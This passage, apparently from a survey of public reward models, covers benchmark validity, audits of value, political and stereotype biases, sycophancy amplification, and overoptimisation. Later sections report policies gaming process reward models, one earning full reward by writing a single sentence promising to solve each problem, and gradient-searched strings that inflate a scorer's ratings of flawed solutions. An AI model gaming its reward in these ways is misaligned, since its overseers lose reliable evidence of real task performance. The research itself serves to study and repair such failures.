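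A high rank still depends on the choice of benchmark. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists three older public reward models whose averages over a wider set of tests are almost equal, between 61.6 and 61.9, but whose scores on RewardBench 2 alone range from 45.5 to 58.1. Zhilin Wang also notes that, in Skywork's results, RewardBench 2 had a correlation of only 0.03 with PPE Preference, a test of agreement with human preferences.

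### What a high score predicts

Testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, while each of Ai2's reinforcement learning runs took two days on 16 chips. A benchmark that predicted the results of training would save developers much of that computing, so Malik and colleagues checked how well RewardBench 2 predicted them.

The RewardBench 2 paper first examined best-of-n, with each of 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers per prompt. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model Ai2 had trained on example conversations, and the prompts came from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on those tests. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and scores in the Maths domain predicted results in both maths and coding well.

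The correlation may be weaker with better language models. Ai2 tried three stronger ones but found that too many of their 16 answers were right, which left the reward models little to choose between. Still, VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* quotes Lambert recommending the benchmark for choosing reward models to do this kind of selection and to filter data.

The results were very different for reinforcement learning. The team trained the same Tulu model with PPO using each of 17 reward models, then averaged each trained model's scores on nine tests. The Tulu model's average before this training was 54.1. The table shows seven of the runs.

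| Reward model started from | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Ai2's and Skywork's | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Ai2's | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Ai2's | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork's | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Ai2's and Skywork's | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Ai2's | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
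| Tulu 8B SFT | Ai2's, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identified very bad reward models. The one in the last row scored far below chance because Ai2 had deliberately trained it on flipped labels, and training against it lowered the policy's average by 16 points. Among adequate reward models, the benchmark score made little difference to the results. Nine of them, all from the Tulu family and trained on pairs that included Ai2's, had benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, yet their policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation across those nine runs is about −0.26, but nine runs are too few for that to be evidence of a link in either direction.

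Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, but training with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. It had started from Llama 8B Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Although Meta and Ai2 built both from the same Llama base model, changing the reward model's starting model had a stronger effect than changing the preference pairs. The gap remained when the team weakened the penalty for drift.

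Malik and colleagues did not establish why the match matters so much. They tested only one policy and one algorithm, and only reward models that split text into tokens the same way the policy does. Their result is a reason not to pick a reward model by rank, but Amazon's gains with Rufus-Air show that a mismatch does not always ruin training.

Part of the problem is that accuracy gives every wrong ranking the same weight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that some errors do no harm in training and some help. Its alternative measures, which weight errors by the harm they are expected to do, usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, but the correlation could still be weak.

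Good results in one domain may not carry over even to a similar test. Skywork's Llama reward model has one of the better scores in RewardBench 2's precise-instructions domain. Chen and colleagues list its results on IF-RewardBench, which measures how well a model ranks several answers by how closely they follow instructions. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. Skywork's model averaged 0.133, compared with 0.524 for Skill-RM.

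### Public reward models as graders

Researchers also use public reward models to grade other language models. They give two models the same prompts, score both sets of answers with the reward model, and count how often each model's answer scores higher. This method is cheap and repeatable, since anyone can download the same weights and get nearly the same scores. A private reward model is harder to rely on for this because the company that owns it can change or withdraw it.

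Scoring answers one at a time also avoids the verdict reversals common in chat-model judges. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a generative judge reversed its verdict on 22% of items, compared with 0.2% for a reward model. But the reward model had a stronger bias towards long answers. When the correct answer was the shorter one, the reward model's accuracy fell from 48% to 8% and the generative judge's from 56% to 34%.

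A reward model may also favour answers from language models in its own family. Malik and colleagues had many reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built from Llama ranked Llama's answers somewhat higher than other reward models did, and those built from Qwen and Tulu favoured their own families in the same way. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it persisted when the team separated the reward models by training data. If two language models are close in quality, this preference could decide which one ranks higher.

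The problem is much worse when a policy has trained against the reward model that grades it. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will on average score about 2.5 points above a typical answer, with half of that gap due to better quality and half to error in its favour. Grading that answer with the same reward model would show the full 2.5-point improvement, while a grader with unrelated errors would show about 1.25. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap, because the policy can learn to write new kinds of answers that the reward model overrates.

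*R-Align* (2026) reports a case in which the reward failed to show that a policy was getting worse. The experiment used two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with similar accuracy on benchmarks that included RewardBench 2. Each trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of general ability, science and maths, coding, and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

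Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which may have helped it. But the benchmark scores did not predict the collapse either. Raychev and colleagues similarly found that more accurate judges of stories often trained worse policies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for this difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces.

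A fair grader therefore needs to make different mistakes from the reward model used in training. A second public reward model may be too similar to the first. For example, one of Skywork's first models was trained mostly on ArmoRM's labels, so ArmoRM could also give inflated grades to a policy trained against that Skywork model.

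## Audits of the values inside public reward models

RewardBench and similar tests reveal little about how a reward model scores answers to questions with no right answer, where the scores depend on the values it has learned. Researchers were calling for outside audits of reward models by 2023, and open weights make such audits possible without the owner's consent. Auditors can score as many answers as their computing power allows, use the model's gradients to search for answers with extreme scores, and train variants of the model to find out where a preference came from.

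### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. Because they scored every token, the researchers didn't have to guess in advance which answers might expose a bias.

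Nine of the ten models, including ArmoRM and three from Skywork, were in the top 20 on RewardBench, but they still disagreed a good deal. Two GRM models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one started from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also rated "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to broken fragments of code, so reversing the sign of the score would favour abuse with the first and gibberish with the second.

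To compare the reward models with people, the team had the models rank more than 7,000 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, two reward models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way, while a reward model and the website's visitors agreed on about 65%. Chance agreement would be 50%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

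Changing "best" to "greatest" in the question had little effect on the scores. Changing it to "worst" raised the scores of negative words, as it should, but did not simply reverse the ranking. "Depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers to both the "best" and "worst" questions, and many fragments scored badly on both. When the question was positive, most of the models also distinguished more sharply among good words than among bad ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may come from asking annotators which answer is better and never which is worse. Such a model could be poor at telling a bad answer from a dangerous one.

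Common words also tended to score higher, in all ten models with "best", eight with "greatest" and seven with "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the team repeated the analysis with each word's emotional tone held constant. The effect then remained in two models with "best", five with "greatest" and eight with "worst", so it is fairly solid for "worst" and doubtful for "best".

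Most troublingly, both GRM scorers gave some ordinary words for minority groups scores close to their lowest. A middling score would mean little, because the name of a group is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. But the website's visitors answered a similar question and ranked "Black people" far higher than the reward models did.

| Item | Rank among the website's visitors | Average rank across the reward models |
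|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not receive, but it is hard to attribute a gap of more than 6,000 places to these differences. The team argues that these words appear disproportionately in offensive answers that annotators rejected, so the models learned to give the words themselves low scores. Hate speech filters have had the same problem. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not trace the low scores to particular training examples.

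One-word answers are far from normal use, so the team also searched for longer ones with a method borrowed from research on jailbreaks. The method repeatedly swaps tokens in a string, using the reward model's gradients to find swaps that raise or lower the score. The highest-scoring strings were often ungrammatical jumbles of praise, emoji and formatting marks that no annotator would prefer to a sensible answer. Developers can use these strings to repair a reward model, but others can use them just as well to fool it.

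### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Model Interpretability* left open whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was specific to two scorers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a January 2026 follow-up by much of the same team, tested this with a word list from psychology. The list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("family", "friendship"). The team expanded the list's word stems into 963 full words and used the nouns for the main comparison. The team also wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good and half for something bad.

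On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative questions, which suggests the models weren't merely favoring certain words regardless of the question. Results for a second list, of moral terms, were less clear. Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher on both positive and negative questions, which looks more like a bias toward the words themselves than a value.

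The difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so even their top ten included more communion words than agency words.

The team then looked for the same pattern in the language models from which the scorers had started. Llama gave agency words relatively high probabilities and Gemma did the same for communion words, even before either company had trained its model to follow instructions. To see which words separated the two most, the team used the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/τ). Running the formula backwards gives the reward that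 would turn one language model into another:

r = τ × log(q / p) + a constant for the prompt,

where p is the answer's probability in the first model and q its probability in the second. On its own, this gives huge values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The team therefore weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

Suppose Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5. The score is the mean probability, 0.3, times the natural logarithm of the ratio, 1.61, or about 0.48. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a much larger logarithm, 6.9, but its score is practically zero. When the team compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings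 of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the team also trained its own from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using identical settings and data. One pair of runs used about 77,000 of Skywork's preference pairs, and others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stopped closing. While it narrowed, the Llama-based model's scores rose for words such as "families" and "compromises", and the Gemma-based model's score rose for "choice".

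The number of pairs mattered more than their source, which made little difference. The team estimates that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more. That was not enough for a scorer built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma. Its gap with the Llama-based scorer did not narrow during training on Skywork's pairs and persisted with 106,000 pairs from the other dataset. The public GRM scorers still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may preserve its leanings too.

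The team's own training runs may overstate how persistent these values are, because the team trained a small set of added parameters and left the base model's original weights fixed. Skywork's second generation would be a good test because it includes Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models trained on the same 26 million pairs.

This complicates Ai2's advice that developers build the reward model from the same starting model as the policy. A reward model built that way probably shares the policy's leanings, so it is less likely to correct them.

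### A tilt towards agreeing with the user

Endorsing a user's factual mistake, which researchers call sycophancy, is a fault, whereas ranking love above freedom is a matter of taste. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training against a reward model makes sycophancy worse.

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. Some of the policy's answers agree with the user, and others correct the mistake. The reward model's tilt toward agreement is the average score it gives the agreeing answers minus the average score it gives the correcting ones. If the tilt is positive, lightly training the policy with that reward model makes the policy agree more often.

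With stronger training, the whole spread of scores counts. Let a be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/τ) over the agreeing answers and M₀ the average over the correcting ones. The best policy under the drift penalty then agrees with probability

a × M₁ / (a × M₁ + (1 − a) × M₀).

If the starting model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, training raises agreement to 40% with τ = 1 and to 65% with τ = 0.5. A starting model that agrees only 1% of the time reaches 2.7% with τ = 1, so a model that already gives the correction almost every time has some protection from a reward model that favors agreement.

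Training can also reduce agreement even when the average scores favor it. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 5. The tilt is positive because the corrections average only 0.25. Weak training (τ = 5) raises agreement from 20% to 22%, but stronger training (τ = 1) lowers it to about 8% because the policy learns to write the excellent corrections.

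Shapira and colleagues measured this tilt using factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, half with an instruction to support the user and half with an instruction to be accurate. They scored these with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, including Peking University's Beaver. Correction had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%, which is often enough to matter. The larger models did no better than the smallest.

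Besides changing agreement, the two instructions may have made the supportive answers warmer or more assertive, and the team did not control for tone or length. The three scorers are weaker than today's leading ones, but *One Bias After Another* reports that sycophancy persists in newer models from Skywork and Ai2. *reward-lens* found that a Skywork scorer and ArmoRM strongly penalised sycophancy, though it tested only two pairs of answers.

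Shapira and colleagues next checked whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by the sign of the tilt, had a different language model write new answers, and picked among them with best-of-n. As n grew, the chosen answers agreed with mistaken users more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative one. This is good evidence that the measure works, because the answers used to calculate the tilt came from other models.

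The evidence from training is weaker. The language model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before it, but the team used existing checkpoints and does not say that any of its three scorers was used in that training. The increase is consistent with the theory, but it does not show that the biases the team measured were the cause.

In the team's idealised analysis, the tilt comes from annotators who prefer agreeing answers to correct ones. The team suspects but has not tested that this is worst when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the answers, since that person may share the misconception. As a remedy, they derive a penalty of τ × log(M₁ / M₀), which is subtracted from the score of agreeing answers whenever the tilt would increase agreement. In the example with a constant one-point advantage, the penalty is one point and cancels the bias exactly. Applying the penalty requires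 a reliable detector of agreement, and the team has not trained a policy with it. Someone could also use the same detector to add a bonus for flattery instead.

### Political leanings and stereotypes

Political bias is harder to define, because people disagree about what counts as neutral scoring. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, kept similar in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, though these also had different training data. It was especially wide on climate change, but right-leaning statements about taxation scored slightly higher than left-leaning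 ones.

The team then trained 12 kinds of reward model, one for each combination of three model sizes and four datasets. The datasets contained only true and false statements, with political content removed. Eleven of the 12 still favoured left-leaning statements. One possible explanation was that false statements and right-leaning ones share patterns of wording, such as more negations. Tests with a simple model based only on three-word sequences supported this for one dataset but not the other three, so the cause remains unknown.

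*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual aims of alignment, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, correlate with left-leaning principles. On that view, the bias results partly from the goals developers chose. Harmlessness cannot explain the left lean of the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained only on facts, but a link between honesty and the statements on climate change might explain some of it.

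*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven public reward models to score answers to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. The ranking of groups by closeness tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Prompting a model to take a particular group's view did not remove the bias.

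Turning scores into percentages is a problem because each reward model has its own scale. If two options score 0.1 and 0, the method gives them 52% and 48%. If they score 4 and 0, it gives them 98% and 2%, although the order is the same. A reward model with a narrow scale therefore looks like a group whose members are divided. This may partly explain why groups with strong political views matched the reward models poorly, and it makes the results hard to compare with those of Fulay and colleagues.

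A reward model can look neutral on average while favouring stereotypes in some categories. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tested which sentence reward models chose when given a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical one. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 chose the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, but the rate was 64% for gender, 58% for occupations and 43% for race. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite.

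Small changes in the test can greatly change the results. When two sentences differed only in whether a word was male or female, a Skywork model scored the male version higher 73% of the time. This fell to 61% after the team added an instruction to complete the sentence. ArmoRM showed almost no preference on that test, yet it had the strongest gender stereotypes of the five models the team studied closely.

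### Whether a scorer's bias survives training

In theory, a policy will move towards whatever its reward model overrates if the policy's answers already differ in the relevant way and the bias is large enough to affect which answer scores highest. Many of the strangest findings do not meet the first condition. A chat model almost never replies with a fragment of code, so the low score for that fragment is unlikely to affect its training. Most everyday prompts also don't call for a choice between love and freedom.

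The low scores for identity groups are more worrying on this account. A policy might answer a question about history or health with or without mentioning a minority, and a reward model that gives a low score to the minority's name would favour the answer that leaves it out. Nobody has measured this effect in a trained policy, and the rest of a full answer could easily affect the score more than one word does.

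The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the influence of the reward model's biases, but it also preserves the starting model's own biases. If both models come from Llama, the penalty and the reward may favour the same values.

The best-of-n test directly links a scorer's bias toward sycophancy to the answers it selects, and length bias has appeared repeatedly in trained policies. Biases can also reach a policy through data that a scorer has filtered. The audits of agency, politics and stereotypes examined only reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* infers an effect on trained models from the highest-scoring words, but the team did not train a policy to check. Because the team has published the scorers from its controlled runs, others could train one policy against the Llama-based scorer and an identical copy against the Gemma-based one. Comparing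 the two policies' answers to open-ended questions would largely settle whether the scorers' value differences carry over.

### When many developers share one scorer

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each person using it and still leave everyone worse off. This happens because the failures coincide. Suppose each scorer has a 30% chance of a serious flaw, and ten developers each need a scorer. Whether they share one or use ten independent ones, an average of three developers will end up with a flawed scorer. But if they share, there is a 30% chance that all ten will. With independent scorers, that chance is about six in a million, so users would almost always have an unaffected model to turn to.

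Public reward models share some biases but not others. The ten that Christian and colleagues audited clearly differ in their values, with some favouring male wording and others female wording. A developer who picks a second model will therefore avoid some of the first one's biases. The preference for gender stereotypes is much more widespread, though, and reward models built on the same base model tend to have similar biases. Many were also trained on overlapping data. Using several reward models together may cancel out their individual biases but would leave any they share.

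Nobody knows how many developers rely on any one reward model. Download counts don't show this, because a download may lead to a training run, a bias audit or nothing. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) notes that the outputs of different model families increasingly resemble one another, and that researchers most often blame post-training, the stage in which developers use reward models. Training on text from the same few language models could have a similar effect, so the resemblance alone doesn't establish that shared reward models are the cause.

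Sharing also has an advantage, since one audit of a popular scorer serves everyone who uses it. Private scorers may have the same faults without anyone outside the company finding out. But releasing a corrected scorer does not fix policies already trained against the old one. Their developers would have to learn of the problem and retrain them, and outsiders can identify the affected policies only if the developers have named the scorer they used.

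## Process reward models that were gamed in training

An audit can identify texts that a reward model overrates, but only training shows whether a policy would learn to write them on its own. In March 2026 a team based mostly at UC Berkeley published the results of training a policy against each of two public process reward models. Both policies learned to earn high rewards while solving almost none of the problems, even though the reward models check the working as well as the answer and so should be harder to game than a model that gives the whole text one score.

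### How steps get their labels and scores

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scores a step by estimating whether it is correct, while Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. A sentence that restates the question is correct, so the Qwen model can give it the maximum score even though it brings the solution no closer to the answer.

The most direct way to label steps is to have people read each solution and mark the first wrong step. They usually stop there because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake. Human labelling is expensive, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes two common alternatives. In the Monte Carlo method, a language model finishes the solution several times from each step. If six of eight attempts reach the known answer, the step gets a label of 0.75.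 This method takes a lot of computing, and a wrong step can get a high label if the language model recovers from it. In the implicit method, developers train a model only on whether final answers are right, but design it so that they can calculate step scores from its scores for partial solutions.

Suppose a model has learned to give each step a probability c of being correct. The probability that the first error comes at step j is then

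c₁ × c₂ × … × c_(j−1) × (1 − c_j).

If the model assigns the steps of a three-step solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, the probability that the first error comes at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The probability of no error is about 0.22. Training raises the model's probability for the labelled position.

To combine the step scores, developers usually take the last score, the product of all the scores, or the lowest score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, these rules give 0.8, 0.19 and 0.3. The last score suits a model like Skywork's, whose final estimate already reflects the earlier steps. The lowest score suits a model that detects mistakes, because one mistake can ruin a solution. But under the product and lowest-score rules, an extra step can never raise the combined score and may reduce it. One harmless sentence that scores 0.99 therefore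 beats a complete, correct solution whose weakest step scores 0.9.

### Two training runs

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students. The process reward model's score was the only reward, though the team also tracked how many answers were right.

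In the run with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. Accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning.

With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contained no mathematical error, so it earned full reward under the lowest-score rule.

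AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, so the policy had little chance to earn reward with correct solutions. In these runs, the two scorers rewarded bad solutions. Training against a process reward model does not always fail, since Gadetsky and colleagues improved accuracy this way with easier problems and mostly stronger policies.

Tests on fixed solutions had given some warning. Tiwari and colleagues altered existing solutions or their questions and measured the average change in score, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of both scorers.

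| Change | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning is too strong for the Qwen model, which heavily penalised changed numbers and false assumptions. Its weakness seems to be that its scores depend little on the question. It scored solutions almost as highly with no question, which is consistent with it rewarding a sentence that answers nothing. The evidence on swapped questions is less clear, because the paper's text describes Skywork's model as the one that reliably penalises them, while its table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen's.

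### Separating style from content

The Skywork run did not show whether the policy had learned better but still inadequate mathematics, or only a style that the scorer rewarded. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not seen in training. They reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics and scored them again.

| Solutions | Average reward |
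|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The team attributes the 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content.

The content share does not show that reasoning improved, because accuracy had barely moved and more elaborate but still wrong mathematics would also survive rewording. The style share is uncertain too, because the test had no reworded solutions from the untrained policy for comparison. The earlier test supports the team's reading, since rewording ordinary solutions hardly changed their scores, but it used Skywork's larger model.

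The two tests' different results show that a reward model's scores can barely change when people reword ordinary solutions, even if the model gives higher scores to certain styles that a policy finds in training.

### How true quality rises and then falls

OpenAI researchers had measured this kind of failure four years earlier. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

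The team plotted these scores against the policy's drift from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. For best-of-n, the drift follows directly from the number of samples:

drift = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using the natural logarithm. Choosing the best of 4 answers gives 1.39 − 0.75, or about 0.64. Choosing the best of 16 gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. With d as the square root of the drift, the gold score closely followed the curve

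R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 2 and β is 0.5, we get these results:

| Answers sampled | Drift | True quality gained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.79 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.32 |

In this example, sampling 60,000 answers gains hardly more than sampling four. The constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues tested the formula against real results. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for 60,000 well.

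The fall in quality means that the scorer must be especially unreliable for the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds. If its errors were just random, independent and bell-shaped, more selection would bring smaller and smaller improvements but would never lower quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation. A reward model reduces many qualities to one number, so a sound proof and a fabricated one can get the same score, and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

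Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in true quality under reinforcement learning, described by R = d(α − β log d), where R is true quality and d measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak. The usual penalty for drift did not improve true quality at a given drift. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the team warns that this may depend on the settings. Larger policies peaked at nearly the same drift as smaller ones, whereas NVIDIA later found that larger policies exploited its scorers more.

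Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Withholding reward models would not prevent this form of over-optimisation as long as preference data were available.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a drift limit of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

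√(the smaller of log M and K).

Allowing more drift, K, helps only until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the comparisons hold too little information to guide further improvement. Adding comparisons helps slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by about 40%.

The team tested the data part of the rule with NVIDIA's public 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model, so others can repeat the experiment. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its labels and used each to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The rule accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain, though for the smallest reward model, a rule based on log M without the square root fitted about equally well. The team did not train any policies or use human preferences, so the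 rule is not yet a reliable guide to when a developer should stop training.

### Flawed answers that scalar reward models prefer

Ordinary scalar reward models also reward bad answers that look good. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test made of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one designed to appeal to a scorer. Two New York lawyers wrote or revised the questions and sound answers for the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, working from language-model drafts and existing legal tests. GPT-5-mini then made each flawed answer by adding one flaw to the sound answer while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flaws included invented authority, missing steps in an argument, flattery of the user's position and the removal of necessary caveats. The other 419 pairs came from RewardBench's Chat Hard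 category.

The team set aside some of the legal pairs for developing a repair and tested eight public scalar scorers on the remaining 967. The scorers preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the worst failures were on pairs where one answer lacked needed caveats. A GRM scorer with 3 billion parameters preferred the properly qualified answer in only 21% of those pairs, and FsfairX, one of the filters used for Magpie, did so in 40%.

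Skywork's older 8-billion-parameter model had the highest overall score, but the pairs from RewardBench raised its score, and developers may have tuned their models for those pairs. It got about 89% of them right, compared with 80% of the new legal pairs. On the legal pairs alone it ranked fourth, and a 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 scorer led with 83%.

As with other reward model benchmarks, these percentages do not predict how training against each scorer will go. But the failures occur in scorers of widely varying sizes from several developers, so switching to another public model is unlikely to remove the risk.

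### What open weights give attackers and repairers

Two of the three attacks in *Reward Under Attack* require only the reward model's scores. One alters a solution and scores it again, and the other uses reinforcement learning. A private reward model that people can query online is therefore vulnerable to both, although its owner could limit or monitor the queries. The third attack requires the weights because it uses the model's gradients to search for short strings that raise the score of a flawed solution.

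With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, a string of 100 tokens raised the average score of eight flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95. It also raised the average for eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model was much more resistant: its average on the new problems rose from 0.32 to 0.38. The search for such a string failed against Qwen's model. But resistance to one attack is poor evidence of resistance to another, since Qwen's model gave full reward to an empty promise during training.

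Someone who games a scorer while training their own policy mostly harms that policy. The danger to others is greater when a scorer filters or ranks text that strangers submit. If that scorer is a public model, an attacker can revise text on their own computer until it scores well, and the operator never sees the failed attempts.

People repairing a reward model can run the same searches. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) present REFORM, which uses a reward model's own scores to find its mistakes. The scores steer one language model towards good answers that the reward model scores too low and another towards bad answers that it scores too high. Pathmanathan and Huang keep the examples that the reward model ranks in the wrong order, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain the reward model from scratch. They applied this to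 reward models they had trained on two public datasets about safety.

The additions enlarged each dataset by about 10%. Accuracy on normal test pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. On average, the repaired scorers lost less accuracy when the team padded answers, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled words, but they did slightly worse when capitalisation changed. Policies trained with the repaired scorer produced text that was about as readable as before and slightly less harmful.

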